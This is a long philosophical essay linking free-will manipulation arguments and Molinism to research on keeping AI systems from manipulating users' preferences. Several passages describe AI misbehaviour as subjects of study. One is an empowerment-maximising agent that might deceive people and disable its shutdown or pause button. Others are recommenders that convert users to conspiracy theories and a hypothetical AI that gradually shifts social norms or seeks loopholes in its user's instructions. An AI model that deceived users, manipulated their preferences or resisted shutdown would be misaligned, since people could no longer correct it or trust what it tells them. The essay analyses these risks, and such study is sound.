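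In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, Michael McKenna defends compatibilism by running Pereboom's series of cases backwards, starting with the Plum who had a normal upbringing. This Plum can feel remorse or pride, resents injuries, is grateful for kindness, and had a full moral education. Someone undecided about whether determinism rules out freedom shouldn't be sure that he is unfree, since that is the point in dispute. But if neighbouring cases don't differ in any relevant way, the same uncertainty must apply to the trained Plum, the programmed Plum and the one with the radio device. McKenna concludes only that it isn't clear that the radio-controlled Plum acts unfreely, and he grants that the radio device gives Pereboom some intuitive advantage.

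McKenna's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks Pereboom's series settles the matter, but it is less likely to persuade someone who finds it obvious that the radio-controlled Plum isn't responsible. She can accept that Plum is responsible in all the stories or in none, and conclude from the first that he isn't responsible in the last either. Several critics avoid this conclusion by denying that the stories are alike, since they think the radio device bypasses Plum's own agency altogether. McKenna advises compatibilists not to rely on this objection, because an incompatibilist can usually revise the story to meet whatever condition they say is missing.

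Another reply, like Christman's account of autonomy, is that it matters how people came to have their desires. Mele describes Chuck, who enjoys killing. When he was younger, he had doubts about his cruelty and deliberately trained himself out of them. Sweet Sally was one of the kindest people on earth until a team of psychologists erased her values while she slept and replaced them with Chuck's. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour, sees that this fits all her values, and does it. Sally and Chuck now have similar motives and can reason equally well, but most people would hold only Chuck responsible.

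The reply explains Sally but not Ernie, whose life after conception contains nothing unusual. The reply also suggests that the manipulator may not matter much. De Marco and Cyr discuss Natalie, who undergoes the same change as Sally because of a freak electromagnetic storm. If she isn't responsible either, the sudden loss of her old self excuses her, even though nobody intended it.

The patron's voters differ from Sally because nobody erased their values overnight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that few philosophers have connected such extreme reprogramming with manipulation in everyday life. The children who grew up on the sports ground are closer to Ernie, or to the Plum whose community trained him, and opinion is most divided about these cases. John Martin Fischer, a compatibilist, suggests that our reactions to these stories track whether the person is autonomous,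 and that someone can be responsible without being autonomous. If so, the townspeople may be responsible for how they voted even though the patron damaged their autonomy. Even if they were fully responsible, that wouldn't excuse him, any more than Plum's guilt would excuse the neuroscientists.

### What people think about manipulated agents

Arguments like Pereboom's rely on people's intuitions about a story, and psychologists have tested such intuitions. Phillips and Shaw (2015), in *Manipulating morality*, asked whether people blame someone less when a third party intended him to do what he did. In their first study, 78 adults read about industrial workers who raid a village for food during a famine and kill innocent people. In one version the government caused the famine on purpose, to provoke the attack, and in the other it caused the famine by mistake. In both versions the workers face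 the same hunger and know nothing about the government's plans.

Readers agreed less strongly that the workers should be blamed when the government had planned the attack (an average rating of 4.4) than when the famine was an accident (5.3). A second study, with 334 people, kept the government's plan the same and changed only which village the workers attacked. The workers got slightly less blame for attacking the village the government had in mind (3.9) than for attacking another on the far side of the country (4.3), though readers blamed the government equally in both versions.

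Phillips and Shaw then tested whether the reason was that readers imagined a planned famine as more severe. Their last study, with 300 people and four different stories, asked some readers whether the situation caused the act and others whether the third party made the person do it. Readers thought the situation was an equally strong cause whether or not anyone had planned it. But their agreement that the third party made the person do it was 5.3 when the third party had planned the act and 3.5 when it was an accident. Readers seem to have seen the workers as under the government's control, even though the workers' own position had not changed.

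Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested which features of manipulation matter. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each, using six stories. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops something into a cup of coffee far below. A businessman jumps up, the table goes over, and a man called Cedric falls on his head and dies. The first experiment compared a tourist who planned the death and used a mind-altering drug with a pigeon that dropped a nut by accident. Each of the other six tested a single feature, beginning with whether it mattered that a human set off the events, then turning to what the tourist knew, wanted or did. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far each man was responsible, acted of his own free will, deserved blame and caused the death, and the researchers averaged the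 answers.

| Feature added to the tourist | Businessman's responsibility without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees that the businessman will jump up | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Intends him to jump up | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Also intends Cedric to die | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Uses a drug that makes the businessman want to kill, instead of a nut that splashes him | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The businessman only foresees Cedric's death in the top row but intends it in the others, so the ratings can be compared within a row but not between rows. The tourist's foresight made no reliable difference. The tourist's intentions lowered the businessman's rated responsibility a little, and the drug lowered it a lot. The free will rating fell from 5.2 to 2.8 when the tourist used the drug.

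Part of the effect of intention may be unrelated to manipulation. In several of the experiments, participants also held the tourist less responsible when the businessman wanted Cedric dead, although the businessman acts later and can't have influenced the tourist. People may hold anyone less responsible for a result that somebody else also wanted. The tourist affected the businessman's responsibility significantly more than the businessman affected the tourist's only when the tourist bypassed the businessman's normal thinking.

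These findings give some support in ordinary judgement to Armstrong's distinction between knowing an effect and choosing because of it, since foreseeing someone's reaction seems to matter less than aiming at it. They also count against the idea that the public would see the patron's voters as his puppets. Closing the mill and choosing the holiday week change people's surroundings, and when the tourist did only that, the businessman's rating stayed well above the middle of the scale. But the stories were about killing, and people may excuse a killer less readily than a family that sells its land. Participants also learned exactly what everyone intended. The researchers excluded between 121 and 202 further people from each experiment, mostly for failing simple comprehension questions or taking part more than once.

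American law on entrapment raises a similar issue. Defendants can escape conviction if a government agent induced them to commit a crime they wouldn't otherwise have committed. Phillips and Shaw note that courts have looked at whether the defendant was already inclined to commit the crime and how strong the temptation was. Their results suggest that jurors will also care whether the police created the temptation on purpose.

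### Prediction and control of the circumstances

An agent has to predict people's reactions in order to intend them. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* that predicting a choice doesn't take it away, even if the predictor is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Some people feel that a good enough prediction does take the choice away. But a person's actions already obey the laws of physics, and she still decides what to do. Even if someone simulates her behaviour exactly, she is still the reason for it.

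Nesov tests this on an extreme case. Suppose a superintelligence shows a woman a formal proof that she will vote to sell. She can read it and then vote to keep the land, which would make the proof wrong. The proof could be the reason for her vote only if she were the sort of person who does whatever such proofs predict. Murray and Lombrozo report that a 2014 study by Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter found that ordinary people also distinguish perfect prediction from manipulation.

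Many of Nesov's readers objected that a superintelligence wouldn't need to show her a proof, because it could work backwards from the vote it wanted to the circumstances that would produce it. One reader compared this to boiling water in a kettle, where we don't control each movement of heat but do control whether the water boils. Another granted that she would still be deciding, but argued that if whoever controls the context never fails, her decision is only the last step in a process that starts with someone else's goals.

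Let *v*(*x*) be the town's vote in circumstances *x*. To predict the vote, the patron works out *v*(*x*) for the town's current circumstances. To steer it, he looks for an *x* in which the town votes to sell, and brings it about. Nesov is right that the townspeople decide in both cases, because *v* describes what they would do in each situation. But the readers are also right that the result may no longer depend on them. If the patron can find a suitable *x* whatever *v* is, the town would have voted to sell no matter what it cared about, and the result depends only on what he wants.

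A reader of Armstrong's essay suggested that if you ask an AI to help you buy shoes, and you would end up with blue ones whatever colour you had liked beforehand, the AI is probably manipulating you, whereas an honest helper would let your preferences make a difference. Another reader replied that the shop might only have blue shoes. Similarly, a town voting on whether to sell its common might learn that the land is about to flood so badly that any sensible town would sell. The vote then doesn't depend on the town's tastes, but nobody arranged the flood to influence the vote. So the test has to consider why the circumstances are as they are, as well as whether the result would have been the same. A third reader worried that a manipulator could also interfere with people's ability to imagine what they would otherwise have done.

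Nesov replied that strong enough manipulation replaces the person. If a superintelligence overwrites a woman's mind, the resulting vote isn't hers, because she is no longer there to cast it. In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, he develops this by imagining all the life stories she could have had. Some contain brain-rewriting machines or very skilled swindlers, and in others she grows up with mild, harmless help in thinking for herself. The decisions she would make across the harmless stories could serve as a standard for what is really her decision. No one in the actual world can change that standard, however cleverly they arrange her surroundings.

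This is a better standard than her actual vote in a town that the patron has prepared for her, but it works best against drastic interference. A voter whose holiday falls in the second week of June is still the same person. Her holiday could fall in either week in a harmless life story, and if she votes to keep the common in half of these stories and to sell it in the other half, the standard gives no verdict. Someone would also have to work out how all these lives would go, and in the town only the patron could attempt that.

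A contributor to the forum discussion *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* describes how far control through circumstances could go. If it were very slightly better for you to sip your water at 10:04:22 than at 10:04:25, a superintelligence that cared about everything would arrange your surroundings so that you did. The contributor calls this a total loss of human control, though not necessarily of human agency. An agent with some slack in its preferences might know what you were about to do and prefer something else, but still not act on that preference. This is close to Armstrong's indifference, but it allows the agent to have opinions about what people choose.

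### The God who picks the circumstances

Theologians argued about such an agent long before anyone imagined a superintelligence. In his *Concordia* of 1588, the Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina tried to reconcile God's complete government of the world with human freedom. He thought a free person could have chosen differently in exactly the same circumstances. Plum and Ernie lack this kind of freedom because determinism is true in their worlds.

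Everyone in the debate agreed that God knows everything that could happen and everything that will happen in the world he has decided to create. Molina added that God also knows what every possible person *would* freely do in every possible situation. He called this *middle knowledge* because it comes between the other two. For example, God knows that Peter would freely deny Christ if people challenged him on the night of the arrest. Molinists often cite a story from the First Book of Samuel, in which David, hiding from King Saul in the town of Keilah, asks God whether the townspeople would hand him over. God says that they would, so David leaves and is never handed over.

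God can then govern without overriding anyone. He considers the possible circumstances, sees what people would freely do in each, and creates the ones that fit his purposes. In the notation of the town example, he knows *v* exactly for everyone who might exist, and he chooses *x*.

Molina's first opponents, including Domingo Báñez and other Dominicans, thought that this gave God too little power because it made his knowledge depend on what creatures would do. After years of hearings in Rome, Pope Paul V ended the dispute in 1607 without condemning either side. The more recent charge is that Molina gave God far too much power, and of the wrong kind. If God puts people where he knows they will do what he wants, he seems to manipulate everyone in the way Diana manipulated one man.

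Molinists answer that Peter was able to stand by Christ. The circumstances did not cause his denial. Nor did God's knowledge of it, since God knows what Peter would do only because Peter would do it. God discovers what people would freely do rather than deciding it, and may not like what he discovers. It may be that everyone would do some wrong whatever circumstances God put them in, a possibility that Alvin Plantinga used in 1974 to explain how a good God could have created a world containing evil. So *v* limits God in a way that nothing limited Diana, who could choose Ernie's nature as well as his situation. A stubborn enough voter would limit the patron in the same way.

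They can also point out that God has to choose some circumstances if he creates anyone at all, just as the butler has to serve some breakfast or none. But God can't use Armstrong's solution. If he ignored what people would do in choosing their circumstances, he would be creating blindly, and Molinists value middle knowledge because it gives God control over how history turns out. Molinists usually say instead that God intends people's good acts and only permits the bad ones, which he foresees, for the sake of some greater good. This answer depends heavily on the distinction between intending and foreseeing. A God who considered all the available worlds and chose this one, with Peter's denial in it, is hard to compare to a doctor who regrets a side effect.

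Robert Adams raised a different difficulty in 1977. If Peter's choice is free in Molina's strong sense, nothing about Peter or his situation settles what he would choose, so it is hard to see what could make it true that he would deny Christ in a situation that never arises. If Adams is right, even God has only probabilities to work with. This would protect the town only a little, since a patron who wants many votes can still win a lot of them by relying on good odds.

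The most persuasive part of the Molinist defence is that God arranges people's lives for their own good, out of perfect love, and with whatever authority a creator has over what he has made. Many believers find this enough, but none of it applies to the patron, who wants the land for himself and whose only authority over the town comes from his money.

Even a creator may lose the standing to blame people for what he arranged for them to do. Patrick Todd imagines a God who designs a deterministic world knowing that Ernie will kill a man named Jones for selfish reasons. It seems absurd for this God to blame Ernie. Todd takes that as evidence that Ernie isn't blameworthy, but critics whom De Marco and Cyr cite reply that God may lack the standing to blame Ernie because God is involved in the crime, while other people can still blame him. Molina's God leaves people freer than Todd's does, but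 he too chose the circumstances in which they act. If the families who sold the common come to regret it, a neighbour who voted against the sale may fairly remind them that they voted for it. The same reminder would be harder to accept from the patron if he had closed the mill to get their votes.

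## Attempts to build the restraint into machines

The patron can swear to respect the town and work out later what that involves, but people who build AI systems often can't put that off. They train a system by giving it an *objective*, a score that it learns to make as high as possible. If a system earns points when people click on articles, it will learn whatever gets clicks, which may include changing what people like. A designer who wants to prevent this has to specify exactly which influence should not raise the score.

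### Removing the incentive

Armstrong's imaginary butler knows how breakfast affects Petrov's decision but ignores this when choosing what to serve. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns a similar idea into a training method for handling what it calls *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to set a score for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example. It may be unethical to specify which beliefs users ought to have, so the method is meant to give the system no reason to push beliefs in any direction.

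The method starts with a diagram of causes. If the patron is deciding whether to build his sports ground, one chain of arrows runs from his decision to his finances and on to his payoff. Another runs from his decision to the townspeople's tastes and then, through the vote, to the same payoff. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its payoff. Farquhar and colleagues remove every arrow through which the agent's actions affect people's tastes, but keep the arrow from tastes to payoff. The agent still takes account of what people want, but it calculates as if it couldn't change what they want.

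Let *Z*(*a*) be the tastes people will have if the agent does *a*, and let *U* be the agent's payoff, which depends on its action and people's tastes. An ordinary agent chooses the *a* that maximises *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)). The new agent chooses the *a* that maximises *U*(*a*, *Z*(*d*)), where *d* is some default action, such as doing nothing. Both calculations assume some policy for the agent's later actions.

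Suppose the sale is worth 10 to the patron, and building the ground would cost him 2 and raise the chance of a vote to sell from 0.3 to 0.6. He can also charge for tickets. If he doesn't build, his expected payoff is 3 by either calculation.

| If he builds | Ordinary calculation | Calculation with tastes held at the default |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets bring in 1 | 6 + 1 − 2 = 5 | 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 |
| Tickets bring in 3 | 6 + 3 − 2 = 7 | 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 |

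When ticket sales are poor, only the ordinary patron builds the ground. When they are good, the restrained patron builds it too, and the children still lose interest in the common. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may still systematically affect the delicate part of the world as a side effect of something else.

The agent may also use a change that it caused by accident. In one of their tests, a simulated agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but the agent has to barge a person into the river to use it. An ordinary agent does this, while an agent with the new objective takes the long path. When the researchers gave this agent a one in ten chance of acting at random, it sometimes knocked the person in by mistake and then took the short path. They think this is often what we want, since the agent didn't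 push anyone in order to get past. By the same logic, a patron who built the ground for the ticket money could call the vote after noticing, twenty years later, that nobody cared about the common any more.

The second test simulated a system that recommends articles to users who grow more interested in whatever topics they see. The new objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in their preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate system causes more because it shows people the same topics more often.

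So the method is safe only if the delicate thing is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear from many sides. The persuasion experiments give this some support, because most of the change in opinion wore off within months. But Farquhar and colleagues also describe how stability could fail. If the articles that most interest a reader, given her present views, would also radicalise her, then an agent that aims only to interest her will radicalise her.

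### Penalising departures from a baseline

Another approach is to penalise changes to users' preferences, whatever the motive. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on past records of what users saw and chose to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. People's preferences change anyway, so not every change from a user's starting preferences can count as bad. As one baseline, the researchers therefore used the shifts that would occur if the system showed users items at random, which they called *natural* shifts.

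Their objective adds up three scores for each item a user picks. The first is how much she enjoys it with her present preferences, the second is how much she would have enjoyed it with her original ones, and the third is how much she would have enjoyed it with her natural ones. A system that turns a gardener into a gambling enthusiast does well on the first score and badly on the other two. Carroll and colleagues tried this on simulated users whom a recommender could make more predictable by moving their preferences:

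| Recommender trained for long-term engagement | Present preferences | Original preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, but the system mostly showed the simulated users things they would have liked anyway. These users followed rules the researchers had written, so the result shows that the method can work, but not how well it would work on real people.

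The penalty also applies to good influence. Suppose old mine workings make the common dangerous, and a shepherd would never have found out for herself. If the patron tells her, she will want to sell. Because she wouldn't have wanted to otherwise, this counts as a shift from her natural preferences, just as the effect of a successful lie would. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes can't be complete, and that the method will penalise some harmless systems. They would have preferred to compare users with people who could see and take in all the available content, but nobody can collect data on such people, so they settled for random items.

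The baseline can also already be corrupt. If a rival buyer owns the town's newspaper, the rival partly shapes the opinions people would form without the patron, and the penalty would discourage the patron from correcting them.

### Whose judgement counts when preferences change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for an AI system whose users can change their minds, partly because of the system's influence. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. The example raises the question of whether the assistant should obey her earlier or her later wishes.

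Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would now score each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but if he became a believer he would score each one at +100. A system that adds up his scores as he gives them loses 100 on the first exposure and gains 100 on each later one. The total turns positive at the third exposure, so the system converts him.

| The objective scores outcomes by | What gets through or goes wrong |
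|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | The system converts Bob, because he is easier to please afterwards |
| Her judgement at the end | The system has even more reason to change her, since no earlier judgement counts |
| Her judgement at the start | The system holds her to views she would have outgrown |
| The judgement she would have had without the system | It can't help her improve on that judgement, and may still influence her |
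| Her judgement at each moment, with any change to her natural development forbidden | Often the system can do nothing useful |
| Her judgement of the next step only | Some influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
| One judgement that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still move her away from it |
| All the judgements she could come to have, with none worse off than if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

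The approach in the third row can also fail in a less obvious way. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. An assistant that acted on his present ambition would push him into poetry, where he would come to reject that ambition, and would keep encouraging him however miserable he was.

Making a system look only one step ahead stops it from planning to change people through influence that takes time to carry out or to be rewarded. It can still favor misleading headlines, because they get clicks immediately, and only a system that looks further ahead can learn that readers stop trusting them. YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid rewarding such headlines.

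Carroll and colleagues proposed the last objective themselves. It allows only what every version of the person would accept, so no one has to decide which influence is legitimate. Under it, the patron could mend the town's bridge, but he probably couldn't build the sports ground, because the version of the girl who grew up loving the common would object. Like a rule requiring prior consent, the objective would also forbid him to argue anyone out of a prejudice they wanted to keep.

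The numbers in Bob's case don't show that the influence is bad. They could equally describe a boy who hates his reading lessons but will later be glad of them, and most of us would want those lessons to continue. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a case may not be enough to settle which objective is right. They assumed full knowledge of how people judge and how they change, so better data about people won't remove the difficulty. They are still cautiously hopeful, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles the question.

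### Raising people's power

A designer could protect what people are able to do instead of what they want. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined *empowerment* as the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into the later state of the world, or roughly how many different results the agent can reliably bring about. Researchers later trained assistants to raise a single user's empowerment, using approximations because the quantity is hard to compute.

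Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by the goals she could reach. For every goal she might have, they estimate the chance *V* that she would reach it if she tried, given her limits and what other people are likely to do. Her power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of *V*² over all the goals. If she can choose between two outcomes and be sure of getting the one she picks, the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, she has a ½ chance of reaching whichever of the four outcomes she wants, so the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and she has 0 bits.

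They turn each person's power *W*, measured in bits, into a loss of 2 to the power −*W*, and add up the losses. Two people with 1 bit each give a total loss of ½ + ½ = 1. If the agent took away one person's last choice, that person's loss alone would be 1, so the total would be above 1 however much power the other person gained.

Their agent doesn't try to learn what anybody wants. In a small simulated world with a person stuck behind a locked door, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way in all five training runs. Calculations on simple cases suggest that it would avoid overwhelming people with options and would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. An agent like this in the patron's place would have a strong reason not to close the mill, because closing it would greatly reduce what the families could achieve.

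Heitzig and Potham's agent treats people's power as a goal rather than as a side constraint, so it may betray people's trust to increase their power. Suppose shepherds are ruining a common by grazing too many sheep, and each would reduce her flock if she thought the others had. The agent might falsely tell each of them that the others already have. Heitzig and Potham say that it might give people false beliefs about one another where true ones would leave them less able to reach their goals. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, unless it thought people very unlikely to press it, and might disable a pause button if it considered itself very helpful. It might also end up more powerful than the people it serves, such as by making discoveries that only it can use. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase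 people's power overall. Someone who thinks people have a claim not to be deceived will find that hard to accept.

The measure also does not capture changes in what people want, because it counts every goal someone might have, whether or not she has it. The children who grew up on the sports ground could still vote to keep the common if they wanted to, so by this measure they have lost nothing. An agent that cared only about people's power would gain nothing by changing their tastes, but if it also wanted the land, its concern for their power would not stop it from changing their tastes to get it.

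*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to assistants that complete a person's text or code. The researchers train the assistant to write the longest continuation that is predictable enough by a language model's estimate, and then to stop. The assistant handles the routine parts and leaves the important design decisions to the person. This works well for routine code, but predictability is a poor guide to which decisions people should make themselves. The patron, for example, can predict many of the votes, but the voters still have a claim to cast them.

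Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to bystanders when an assistant works for one user. In simulated grid worlds, the assistant reduced a bystander's power while helping its user in between 27 and 96 per cent of the environments they generated. The result depended strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities, and on the environment. For example, an assistant that increased only its user's power could help him buy every track around a common.

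In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an objective that counts everyone's power, and they derive much of its formula from explicit conditions. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total, and adding somebody with unlimited power must leave the total unchanged. They argue that desirable conduct, such as following orders and accepting correction, would result from this objective without separate rules. But the formula measures a person's ability to reach a goal only by how likely the various outcomes are, so a false belief that makes her more likely to reach her goals still raises her measured power.

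### Written principles

Companies also state the restraint in ordinary language. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. The constitution says Claude should not influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and should appeal to their emotions or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It describes Claude being uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone as a warning sign. It also says Claude should help people think for themselves, and consider whether they would endorse relying on Claude if they thought about it.

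These are again the tests of openness and endorsement, with the same weaknesses. The constitution mostly explains its aims and leaves Claude to apply them, but it sets firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or bad values that nobody has noticed.

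Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026 but had not yet used it in training. According to the magazine THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements are easier to check than a ban on manipulation. However, they mostly cover direct interference with the people in charge, so a model could accept every shutdown and still influence whether anyone wanted to shut it down.

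Training may also work against the principles. Developers often train chatbots with a *preference model*, a program that predicts which of several replies people would rate highest. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested whether such a model favours replies that could weaken people's own judgement, such as simply answering when a user asks the chatbot to settle a question of values for her. The researchers generated many candidate replies and found that the one the model rated highest was sometimes of this kind, even though better ones were available. The tendency wasn't strong, but they think ratings of immediate satisfaction may not be enough to train it out reliably. An explicit instruction doesn't guarantee good conduct either, since the model that Akbulut and colleagues told not to deceive people still sometimes used manipulative tactics.

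### Counsel, manipulation and free will

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who works on making brain-like AI safe, doubts that there is a clear line for any of these proposals to capture. He starts from how people ordinarily think about manipulation. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to what Bob wanted. If nobody has lied, we trace it back to what Ahmed wanted and stop there, as though nothing had caused him to want it.

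A person's desires always have causes, such as hunger, upbringing and what other people have told them. Byrnes thinks we call an influence "counsel" partly because we like it and "manipulation" partly because we don't. An agent that modelled people very well would see even their deepest desires as results of circumstances. Byrnes suspects that a very capable AI would come to think of people much as someone balancing a pile of rocks thinks of the rocks, with no notion of letting them decide for themselves.

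Byrnes finds no better definition that suits his purpose. Comparing people with how they would have been otherwise runs into the trouble with true information. Having the AI give information without caring what people conclude is closer to our intuitions. But Byrnes wants AI to explain difficult and unfamiliar truths, and he thinks it can't do that well unless it cares whether people understand. Learning from human judgement fails if the AI can gradually change that judgement. He imagines an AI that wants to fill the world with pleasure and also wants to follow social norms, so it slowly shifts the norms until they allow what it wanted. It needn't think of this as manipulation, just as charismatic leaders usually don't think of their own methods that way.

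His argument concerns a hypothetical future AI designed somewhat like a brain, and he declines to say how far it applies to today's language models. He also makes two claims, one of which could be true without the other. The first is that the distinction rests on a mistaken picture of uncaused choice. This seems too strong. One reader pointed out that we can describe a lie as something that predictably gives a person false beliefs and leads her to act on them in a way that serves the liar. That description doesn't mention free will, and neither do the tests of whether someone chose an influence for its effect and whether the result depended on what the influenced person cared about.

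The second claim is that the distinction won't restrain an agent with strong aims of its own. A good definition wouldn't refute this, because the patron could know exactly what manipulation is and still persuade himself that his leaflet was advice.

Several readers thought that a capable mind must already contain a solution. A mind solves a hard problem by dividing it into smaller aims, and if the part working on one aim could take over the others, the mind would never finish anything complicated. On this view, any general intelligence needs some way for its parts to work together without overwriting one another's goals. For example, a person who needs to buy food may set a reminder for her later self, but she doesn't make herself vomit so that her later self will be hungrier and more likely to go shopping. Designers might extend the same restraint to an AI's dealings with people.

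Byrnes answered that human minds don't have such separate parts. People concentrate on one thing at a time while the larger aim stays in the background, and they sometimes lose sight of it. He thinks this suggests, at most, that an AI should keep people's wishes in mind and drop any idea that would bother them. Another difficulty is that the parts of one mind serve the same overall purpose, so each loses if another is damaged, whereas the patron and the town have no such common purpose. The patron can therefore be scrupulously fair in his reminders to himself and still be unfair in his leaflets to the voters.

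Another reader objected to the suggestion that every case is unclear, since people can consent to having someone change them, as in therapy or coaching. Somebody replied that a fair number of people who consent to therapy later feel that the therapist manipulated them. That is true, but we can still recognise the plain cases even though consent sometimes goes wrong. An AI that avoided only the plain cases of manipulation would be much better than one that avoided none. Byrnes, however, worries about an agent that avoids the plain cases and influences people in the unclear ones.

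A third group thought people could draw the line themselves. A user could tell an obedient AI not to do anything she would consider manipulative, and to report doubtful cases for her to decide. One reader considered the case of an AI that likes pink ponies. If it reported that it kept describing the future in ways that made ponies look attractive, the user could tell it to stop. The critic replied that the AI might look for ways of influencing her that she would stop objecting to once they had worked, or arrange for her not to ask, or for someone else to ask instead. The defender answered that an AI that really wanted to follow her instructions would have no reason to look for such gaps, and would use all its intelligence to keep to what she meant.

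The critic and the defender were imagining different agents. The critic's agent has its own aim and treats her standard as an obstacle, while the defender's has adopted the standard as its aim. The same instruction telling an AI where the line is helps a great deal with the second kind of agent and little with the first.

Another proposal in the discussion tries to take the decision away from the person the AI has influenced. As one reader described it, the AI would act only if the person's possible future selves collectively approved, including the selves she would become if it did something else. Suppose it could show her an advertisement so persuasive that she would devote her life to making paperclips. The self who saw it would be delighted, but most of her other future selves would be appalled once they got honest answers about how that world would turn out, so the AI wouldn't show it.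 Applied to the sports ground, the test would consult the woman who grew up picking blackberries as well as the one who grew up playing football. The test needs a fair way to weigh the possible selves, and somebody has to decide which of them are too damaged to count. The reader guessed that, with an extremely intelligent AI, the test would produce terrible results if it relied only on future humans, and that it would work in practice only if people could hand the judging to an AI they already had good reason to trust.
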